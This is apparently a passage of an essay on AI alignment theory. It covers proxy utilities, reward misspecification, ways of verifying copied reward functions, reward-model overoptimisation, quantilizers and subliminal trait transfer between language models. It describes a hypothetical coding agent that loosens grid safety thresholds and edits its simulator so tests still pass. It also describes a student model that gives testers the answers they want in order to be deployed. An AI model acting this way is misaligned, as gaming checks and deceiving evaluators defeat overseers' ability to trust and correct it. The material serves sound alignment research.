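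Compactness also excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes all values into the range between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states in exactly the same order, so the robot makes the same mistake, but the compactness condition no longer holds. Neth proposed two conditions that avoid both problems:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its lowest value. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
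- **Actual Balance:** some missing attribute is above its lowest value now, and every feasible state in which it is at its lowest value is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

Both conditions hold for Ines when she starts with four hours of each job. The best division includes five hours of tidying, and no division without tidying is worth more than 3.16. If she starts with only two hours of each, her situation is worth 2.83, so Actual Balance fails and the robot that ignores tidiness leaves her better off, at 3.16. An incomplete copy is therefore more likely to help a teacher who starts in a poor situation than one who already has a reasonable balance.

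Neth's conditions concern the end of the process and don't show how soon problems start. But on his account, a better copy is worthwhile when the utility lost in finding and maximising the true utility function is less than the regret from optimising the proxy. For Ines, answering the robot's questions about tidiness is worthwhile if it lowers her utility by less than 1.31.

He also noted, as a secondary point, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only *subset proxies*, which leave attributes out. This matters for copying because a student can include everything the teacher cares about but get the weights wrong, as happened with the simulated Shanghai driver who didn't care about fuel. Someone who doesn't know the right weights might use an unweighted sum. A proxy can also depend on something people don't value but which usually accompanies what they do value.

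### Every attribute included, but with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the model to proxies that include every attribute in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A *tradeoff proxy* is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises, as true utility does, but may trade attributes off at different rates from true utility. Cross and colleagues asked how bad the result can be when a powerful agent optimises such a proxy.

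A proxy is η-*catastrophic* if the expected true utility ends up at η or less as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. This must be true for every starting point and every method of optimisation.

Whether an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues proved that if the set of feasible states is bounded, such a proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. They proved this by constructing, for any state on the frontier, a proxy that has its single highest point there. This is possible because no feasible state is better in one attribute and at least as good in all the others.

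Cross and colleagues compared a true utility of 2a + b with a proxy of a + 2b. Suppose a and b can't be negative and a + b can't exceed 10, so the frontier is the line a + b = 10. True utility is highest at a = 10 and b = 0, where it is 20, but the proxy is highest at a = 0 and b = 10, where true utility is 10. If the person starts at a = b = 4, where true utility is 12, an agent that optimises the proxy makes her worse off, even though the proxy includes everything she values. True utility is at least 10 everywhere on the frontier, so no tradeoff proxy can lead to a worse outcome in this example.

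The size of the error in the weights doesn't reliably predict the size of the loss. A proxy of a + 1.01b also leads to the worst point on the line, while a proxy of 1.01a + b leads to the best one. The loss also depends on the shape of the feasible region. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100 instead, the best state is worth 22.4 and the state chosen by the proxy a + 2b is worth 17.9, so the person loses 20% instead of half. If a and b don't compete, wrong weights do no harm. For example, if each can reach 5 regardless of the other, every tradeoff proxy leads to a = b = 5.

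The theorem also covers proxies that aren't weighted sums, and these can be highest at extremes even when the frontier is curved. Cross and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant, whose objectives are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system has accurate data on both, but some tradeoff proxy is highest when it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

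A tradeoff proxy usually can't lead to the worst feasible state. In the example with a + b ≤ 10, that state is a = b = 0, and every tradeoff proxy rates it below all the others. A total catastrophe is possible only if the feasible region contains a state that every alternative improves on in some attribute and falls short of in another. Cross and colleagues considered such regions possible but not very natural.

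The theorem proves only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that probability, we would need to know how often training produces each possible proxy, which the model doesn't include. The paper's other theorems, about proxies that agree with the true utility function in almost every state, have the same limitation. Cross and colleagues suggested that a preference for simple functions might describe what training produces, but the probabilities would then depend heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. They concluded that it is safer to limit optimisation, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best.

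A tradeoff proxy gives weight only to things the person really values. A copy that also rewards something that is only a means to an end may not lead to the frontier at all, as in the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, where the agent stopped one step short of the goal.

### How much information a safe copy needs

Designers can correct the omissions they find, but a very capable agent may exploit ones that nobody had thought of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much information about the true reward function such an agent would need. They studied *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. These include a copied utility over outcomes but not an imitator's objective, which scores the agent's actions directly.

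For example, a coding agent maintains the software that controls a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout increases. An agent that made random changes would be much less dangerous, since it would struggle to get even one accepted.

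Marklund and colleagues defined a catastrophe as a result whose true reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls below some threshold V† between the scores of two baseline robots. The first is an untrained robot that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It will rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with terrible results. Marklund and colleagues had in mind situations where the superintelligent robot scores close to 0 and the untrained one well above that.

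They proved that an agent with full knowledge of its environment can avoid a catastrophe only if its reward function contains enough information about the true one:

Information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried. Since the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, the reward function must in effect identify about 1/p alternatives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is V†, and the second's is the superintelligent robot's average score plus half its standard deviation. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

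Marklund and colleagues argued that the amount of information required is prohibitive. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the formula doesn't always give such large numbers. If V† = 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Halving the 0.01 adds only about half a bit to D, so D reaches a terabyte only if the second probability is extremely close to zero. A much smaller p would also raise the bound, and p may well be tiny for complete records of everything that happens.

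The most important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, two histories of the power grid that differ by one line in a log file could have unrelated values. Marklund and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and proved a second version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent.

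They argued that grouping probably doesn't help much. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, p is the same for the group as for a single outcome. But we would normally expect a large group to be easier to reach than any one of its members, since the agent needs to reach only one. The theorem's practical importance depends on a general treatment of generalisation, which is still missing.

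Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they called Goldilocks' Law. If a designer has even a very small amount of information about the true reward function, there is some reward function that, when optimised up to some limit, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Ines similarly gained from the incomplete copy as long as the robot stopped at six hours of cooking. But the theorem proves only that a suitable limit exists, and a designer would still have to find it. It is still unknown whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by continually updating its objective.

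### Inferring wants that the teacher never showed

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argued that the values of different outcomes are far from independent. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running from one. A student that learns only from behaviour has to predict such wants from the few it can observe. He called this the *value generalisation problem* and noted that it gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to.

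People solve this problem easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health and other things he presumably cares about. Many of our values are means to more basic ones. A student that knows the teacher's basic values and beliefs about how the world works can calculate the rest.

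He suggested a formula for this. The value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus its *impact* on each of the other outcomes it affects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the same expected value if o doesn't happen. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. To use invented numbers, suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccination would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If the sore arm is worth −2 to her, the vaccination is worth 13 overall. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0 and she wouldn't get vaccinated.

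De Font-Reaulx thought that researchers had overlooked this structure because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated, but not that she values it as a way to avoid the flu. A student that uses IRL might therefore conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, the same confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues studied. It also could not infer that she wants to avoid the flu. He proposed that students instead learn a network of outcomes that includes the causal connections the teacher believes in.

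If he is right, nobody has to list every possible disaster in advance. A student that knows people value their health, warmth and food, and knows what electricity does for them, can work out that they don't want a blackout. This is a good answer to the claim that safe objectives need a prohibitive amount of information, because a few basic values and a model of the world could determine the values of an enormous number of outcomes. This kind of inference works less well when a basic value is missing. A robot that knows Ines loves her baby can infer that she wants a tidy flat so that the baby doesn't swallow anything on the floor, but if she simply likes tidy rooms, it can't infer this from her other wants.

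The robot could still guess that she does, because most people do. The confidence about Macron's cousin also rests partly on assuming that he resembles other people, and Armstrong and Mindermann said that observation alone can't supply normative assumptions of this kind. De Font-Reaulx offered a formula and an argument but no working system, and he knew of no IRL method that included such a hierarchy of values. He called the neuroscientific evidence that people compute values this way overwhelming, but that evidence doesn't show that a machine could recover the whole network from what people do.

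Even a rough inference can help a great deal when returns diminish. Suppose the robot learns that tidiness matters to Ines but gives it only half the correct weight, so that its copy is √a + 0.5√b. It then cooks for eight hours and tidies for two, and she gets 4.24 instead of 3.16. With a tenth of the correct weight, she gets 3.46. These errors are less dangerous than those in the example with 2a + b because the first hours of tidying are so valuable that the robot does some tidying even when the weight is low.

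Inferring values from other values also brings in the teacher's mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx described a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A student with an accurate model of his reasoning would know both that he wants to smoke and that he wouldn't want to if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx left open which of the two the student should act on.

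## Whether a copied utility can be checked before it is acted on

A designer can test a copied utility function before letting the student act on it. The obvious test is to score randomly chosen situations with the copy and ask the teacher whether the scores are right. This measures how often the copy is right, but the student will search for the situations the copy scores highest. An error in one of those matters far more than an error elsewhere, and a random sample can easily miss it.

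### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues worked out how much agreement such a test would have to guarantee. Their simplest world has finitely many states, each with a score from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The test ensures that the copy and the true utility function differ in at most a fraction β of the states. A copy is *catastrophic* if a sufficiently powerful student that optimises it always ends up in the teacher's worst state. Suppose the teacher has some preferences but considers no state perfect, so all her scores are below 1. Then a catastrophic copy can pass the test exactly when

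β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

An error in one state is enough to send the student to the teacher's worst state. If the copy gives that state a score of 1 and matches the teacher's utility everywhere else, the student heads for it because no other state scores 1.

In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. The humans most want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

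| Setting of the switches | Humans' score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The copied utility is right about three of the four settings but ranks the crash highest. A tester could check all four. With ten switches, however, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so a copy can be right about 99.9% of them and still rank a crash highest. A tester who checks 100 settings at random has about a 90% chance of missing the one the copy gets wrong.

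The requirement is less strict if the teacher considers some states perfect. A catastrophic copy must then get all of those states wrong too, because otherwise the student might settle in one of them. If 300 of the 1,024 settings are perfect and the teacher uses at least three different scores, the copy has to be wrong about at least 301 settings, or 29%. A teacher who is easy to satisfy is therefore safer to copy, but an accident is still possible. If the copy scores both the crash and the perfect settings at 1, the student may choose the crash.

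When the state of the world varies continuously, no amount of random testing can rule out a catastrophic copy. A copy passes the test if it differs from the teacher's utility function by more than α in less than a fraction β of the sampled cases. Cross and colleagues proved that for any continuous utility function ranging from 0 to 1, a catastrophic copy can pass, however small α and β are.

The proof adds a thin spike to the true utility function. Suppose a robot controls the temperature of Ines's shower, which can be anything from 0 to 100 °C. She likes 38 °C best, and 100 °C is the worst. The copy is her true utility function with the scores squeezed slightly, so that they all stay below 1, plus a spike over the last 0.04 of a degree that rises to exactly 1 at 100 °C. (The full construction also has a downward spike elsewhere, which gives the copy a score of 0.) A tester who tries a thousand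 random temperatures will miss the upward spike about two times in three, and for any stricter test there is a thinner spike. The tester could deliberately check 100 °C, but that requires knowing the worst state beforehand. Even then, a spike could sit right beside it, where the water is almost as hot.

Cross and colleagues admitted that the spiked function is "not particularly natural" and expected that most natural copies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Like their theorem about tradeoff proxies, these results don't show how often training produces such a copy.

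### When a small error is small enough

A small error does guarantee low regret if it is small in every state. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proved that if the copied reward is never off by more than δ in any state, then

Regret ≤ 2δ / (1 − γ)

In the worst case, the copied utility is δ too high at every step of the student's policy and δ too low at every step of the best policy. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, that is 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 10, so the student loses at most a tenth of it.

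An average error over test cases carries no such guarantee. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explained in *STARC* that accuracy on a test set holds only for situations like those in the set, and optimising a reward necessarily changes which situations come up. The designer could instead have a student optimise the copy, then measure how well the student does by the true reward. The researchers thought this would take a lot of resources, and a bad result could mean either that the copy is wrong or that the training failed.

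A robot can also get good results with the wrong utility function. Suppose Ines likes coffee best, then tea, then juice, but the robot has learned that she prefers coffee, then juice, then tea. As long as there is coffee in the house, the robot always brings the right drink. When the coffee runs out, it brings juice, her least favourite. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an abstract version of this example to argue for comparing the reward functions themselves.

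### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues called their measure EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which the paper calls the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

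D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the two rewards differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 if they are opposites. Suppose Ines's rewards are 1 for coffee, 0.5 for tea and 0 for juice, and the robot's are 1 for coffee, 0 for tea and 0.5 for juice. The correlation is 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5, even though the robot chooses correctly whenever coffee is available.

EPIC also bounds regret:

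Regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is a coverage factor, large enough that neither the best policy nor the student's policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the coverage distribution. If the student makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound no longer applies.

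Even with full coverage, the bound can be very weak. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a uniform coverage distribution can require K = 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of size 1, the bound is 320,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, any two policies differ in return by at most 20, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.00006.

In practice the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where a simulated agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward functions in several ways, measured how far each was from the true one, and then trained new agents on each. They also designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal, much like the spike in the shower.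 The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000 for three coverage distributions, and the true return of agents trained on each reward (closer to zero is better).

| Reward function | Random movement | Expert's routes | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
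| Learned by IRL | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage scores better than any of the learned rewards on the first two measures, and on the expert's routes it scores as close to the true reward as the true reward itself does. Yet it produced the worst agent in the table. An expert who knows the way to the goal never goes near the false goal, so demonstrations are a poor way to check for this kind of error. The mixture of expert and random moves revealed the error because the expert's moves often took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the direct path.

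The IRL result is more worrying for the copying rule, because nobody designed that reward to fail. Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together. The policy did well, with a true return of −5.43, but a new agent that optimised the same reward from scratch scored −27.3. Gleave and colleagues thought the reward was probably reasonable along the routes the original policy took and wrong along those a new agent explores. A student that adopts an inferred reward and then searches for better ways to satisfy it is in the new agent's position. The test covers one simple maze, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

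Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of measures, STARC metrics, with stronger guarantees. Like the distance that Skalse and Abate used in their later work on misspecification, these ignore redistribution as well as shaping and scale. If the student moves from one policy to another that the copy rates at least as highly, the loss in true reward is at most

U × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst policy) × distance

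where U is a constant. With a smaller constant in place of U, the same expression is also a lower bound: there is always some such move that loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC lacks both properties. Its bound depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function, which may have little to do with how much the student can affect. Suppose the rewards are enormous but the best and worst policies differ in value by only 0.01. A student that loses 0.009 has lost 90% of what was at stake, yet the loss would be trivial on the scale of EPIC's bound. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

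STARC gains precision by applying to only one environment at a time, whereas EPIC's bound covers unfamiliar ones. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no measure can give a lower bound for every environment, because in some environments nothing the student does matters. A designer who wants to use STARC for a new kitchen must be able to sample the effects of actions there.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions. The distance between the two rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.856 when measured by a STARC metric and 0.778 when measured by EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the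 distance to its exact opposite was only 1.71. Such estimates can be used to tell which of two copies is better, but not whether either is safe.

All these measures compare the copy with the true reward function, which designers don't have outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggested training reward functions by several methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would catch errors peculiar to one method, but not a mistake that all the methods share, such as a false assumption about how the teacher chooses.

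### A driving test for values

Cross and colleagues treat each state's score as a separate fact in their tests, so checking one switch setting reveals nothing about the others. If the scores follow a known pattern, a few checks can determine all of them. Suppose every score for the ten switches were a constant minus a separate fixed penalty for each switch set to turn. Eleven well-chosen checks would then determine all 1,024 scores, and no setting's score could spike.

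Brown and colleagues used this kind of structure to design what they called a "driver's test" for robots. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the human and the robot use the same features, and that the robot acts optimally for its own weights. Each question asks the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. If A and B have feature totals Φ_A and Φ_B, a robot with weights w prefers B when

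w · (Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0

Each correct answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line or plane. The test is complete when every robot whose weights have not been ruled out would behave optimally by the human's standard. The designer can calculate in advance which questions are redundant and drop them.

In one example, a robot moves around an island where the goal is worth 50 points, an ordinary square −1 and water −50. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. It has to prefer reaching the goal to wandering across more ordinary squares, and prefer ordinary squares to water. The robot doesn't need the human's exact weights, and the same two questions work for every robot, so testing takes much less effort than inferring each robot's reward.

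Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester who can build any environment needs only two environments to check a robot for all those with the same states and reward, even if the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. The method resembles Amin and Singh's use of gambles. Suppose tea is again worth 0.3 of a coffee to Ines, and the tester will accept an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the robot can keep the tea or swap it for a 25% chance of coffee, and it should keep the tea. In the second, the chance is 35%, and it should swap. If the robot passes both tests, it values tea at between 0.25 and 0.35 of a coffee. Each environment contains a similar choice for every other state, so the robot still makes two choices per state. With γ = 0.9, the bound on small errors then limits its regret to 1 in any environment.

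The driving test can fail if the robot cares about something that isn't among the listed features, such as one particular setting of the switches, because questions about those features may not reveal it. The test also assumes that the robot reports its preferences truthfully. A capable student that has already adopted its copied utility function, and expects to satisfy it better once deployed, has a reason to give the answers the tester wants.

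Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment if the tester can observe only the robot's actions and can't assume that the robot is rational. For example, a robot that makes a random mistake once in a thousand choices passes a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time. The researchers proposed shortcuts for choosing informative situations. The resulting tests never fail an aligned robot but sometimes pass a misaligned one.

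People can't usually write down their own weights, so in a driving simulation Brown and colleagues built the tests from comparisons between trajectories. With a simulated person answering, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six of the 100 comparisons collected. Accuracy fell to 72% for a test built from real people's answers in a small pilot study, even though the researchers already knew which features to use.

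### What happens as optimisation increases

Training language models provides evidence about learned rewards that were not deliberately designed to fail. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model acts as a copy of people's preferences. *Overoptimisation* begins when raising the score further makes the answers worse.

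In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured how optimising against a copied reward model affects the true score. Having people judge every answer would have taken too many labels, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model on its labels, then optimised a language model against the second one. This let them check the true score, as the gold-standard model defined it, at every stage. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the second reward model scores highest.

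The true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has moved it. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. According to the formula, the true score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and is back where it started at log d = α/β. So whatever the constants are, the student has lost everything it gained once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

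The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. The same formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, for which the gains disappear when d is twice its value at the peak instead of 2.7 times. Both curves rise and then fall, so removing the explicit reward model didn't solve the problem. Correcting for answer length, one of the simple features that smaller models relied on too heavily, didn't solve it either.

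These results are milder than the theorems about spikes because the true score improved at first and then declined gradually. A designer who could see that score would have time to stop. But the researchers could see it only because they had used another model to define it. Someone who copies a real teacher sees only the copy's score, which keeps rising as the true score falls.

Designers would benefit from knowing how many more demonstrations or comparisons they need before allowing a given amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found that it affected α and β less regularly than model size did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) identifies this as a gap in their work and focuses on how much overoptimisation reduces the performance a student can achieve.

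### Choosing from the top instead of choosing the best

If a test can't rule out a bad error at the top of the copy's ranking, the student doesn't have to choose the top-ranked action. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by the copied utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser.

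The guarantee follows from the definition. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So for any harm that can't be negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

This holds however wrong the copy is, and the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. The rule also fixes in advance how far the student can move from the base distribution, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is exactly log(1/q).

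Suppose the base distribution for the system with ten switches gives all 1,024 settings equal probability. One setting causes a crash and has a true score of 0, but the copy scores it at 1. The other settings have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 (a spread invented for this example), and the copy scores them correctly.

| How the system chooses | Chance of a crash | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
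| At random (q = 1) | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| From the top half | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| From the top 10% | 1% | 0.85 |
| From the top 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| The highest score | 100% | 0 |

The top 10% does better than the top 1%, and much better than the maximiser. But the designer has to choose q without knowing how many settings are wrong or how bad they are. If the copy had been perfect, a maximiser would have scored 0.9, so the caution lowers the score by 0.05 even when there is no error. A 1% chance of a train crash on every choice is also far too high. A system that chose independently at 100 junctions would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one crash.

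The guarantee therefore depends on how safe the base distribution is. Settings that experienced signallers have used would be much safer than random ones, and if none of those settings ever sends two trains into each other, the quantilizer won't either. But restricting the quantilizer to what people already do also removes much of the benefit of copying a utility function. Ines never uses the electric kettle at the back of the cupboard, so a quantilizer based on her habits would leave it there and keep heating water on the stove.

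## Which teacher to copy

Suppose Ines's robot has passed every test and its utility function is an exact copy of hers. It now has her faults too. When it rains, she leaves her rubbish in the shared hallway overnight, because avoiding the trip downstairs is worth 2 points to her. Each of her four neighbours loses 3 points because of the smell, but she doesn't care about that. The robot therefore leaves the rubbish in the hallway. Its regret is 0, although the five residents together are 10 points worse off than if the robot had taken the rubbish downstairs.

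A student that perfectly copies its teacher's utility function can also do more harm than the teacher. Consider a shopkeeper who would cheat her customers if she were sure of getting away with it. She rarely cheats, because she is bad at hiding it. A student with the same utility function who was better at planning would cheat much more often.

### Serving one person or acting well

A student is aligned with an agent if it does well according to that agent's utility function. It acts well if it does what is right, taking into account everyone its actions affect. Being aligned with a teacher and acting well lead to the same behaviour only if the teacher gives other people, and her own future, the weight they deserve.

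One argument for aiming at alignment is that it gives the designer a definite target. Ines's choices are at least evidence of her utility function, whereas people disagree about what acting well requires. A robot that overruled her for the general good would be following its own estimate of it, and if that estimate was wrong, she could not correct it. Responsibility also stays clear, because the neighbours can complain to Ines about the hallway just as they would if she had left the rubbish there herself.

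The argument for acting well starts with those neighbours. They never taught the robot, so their interests count only as far as Ines cares about them. Laws and complaints limit ordinary selfishness, but they developed among people of roughly equal abilities and may not restrain a much more capable student. A company might also run the same copied utility function in a million machines, which would make one person's bad habit a public problem.

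Alignment with one person seems a reasonable aim for a robot that makes breakfast but a poor one for a system that sets rents for a city. A designer who aims for good conduct instead still has to choose a teacher, because in practice the standard for good conduct comes from people or from machines trained on what people have written.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A machine teacher can pass on a trait that nobody can see in its demonstrations. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues largely followed the earlier procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a language model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same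 model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it that it loved any animal, and asked for its favourite. A student trained this way may name the teacher's animal, for example by answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The student acquires the preference through a kind of imitation, not through the copying rule. It never infers a utility function or decides to adopt one. Its training only makes it better at predicting the teacher's outputs, and learning to predict the numbers also gives it the preference. A student that applied IRL to the same lists would learn nothing about cats, because no choice in them depends on cats. The result matters here because developers often train one model on another's outputs, and removing every visible trace of the trait didn't stop the transfer.

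*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the transfer succeeds mainly when teacher and student start from the same initial weights. According to the paper, instructing the teacher to love cats acts like a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations that shifts all its behaviour a little. The student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it reproduce the teacher's numbers. The same direction would presumably represent something else in a model with different weights.

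Only a few of the numbers transmit the teacher's bias. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, where teachers with different biases would write different digits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more or less likely a bias made each token. In sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens on average accounted for 67% of the total difference, and in sequences from a teacher with a tendency towards malicious answers, they accounted for 71%. A developer who knew which biases to look for could leave those tokens out of training, but wouldn't know to do so for an unsuspected bias, which is the greater concern.

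Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a common training method that leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on's *rank* limits how complex a change it can make. With a teacher that favored wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. They suggested that at some ranks the add-on can match the teacher's digits most easily by taking on the bias that produced them.

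The student's system prompt, which gives the model an identity at the start of a conversation, mattered just as much. The student in the table is always the same Qwen model, whatever identity is in its prompt. The last column gives the result at the most favourable rank.

| Name in the prompt during training | Name in the prompt during the test | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
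| Qwen | No prompt | 13.1% |
| Claude | Claude | 75.8% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

A student trained under the name "ChatGPT" almost always named wolves when it was called "ChatGPT" and almost never when it was called "Qwen". When Nief and colleagues switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen", models trained under that name lost almost all of the effect. A tester whose prompt differs from the training prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait completely.

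We shouldn't conclude that the risk is small. Cloud and colleagues found the transfer reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on open models. They saw the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. A developer who has to train on another model's outputs would still be wise to pick a teacher with a different origin from the student.

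### What a language model seems to want

A developer would want to know a language model's preferences before copying them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model without a preference may always say "A".

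The fitted model gives each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the kayak has an average utility of 1, ten dollars has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

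Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

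Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated such exchange rates between countries by fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then comparing the curves. A logarithmic curve turns a modest gap in utility into a large ratio. For example, if a were 0.5 for both countries (an invented value), a utility gap of 1.15 would give a ratio of about ten to one.

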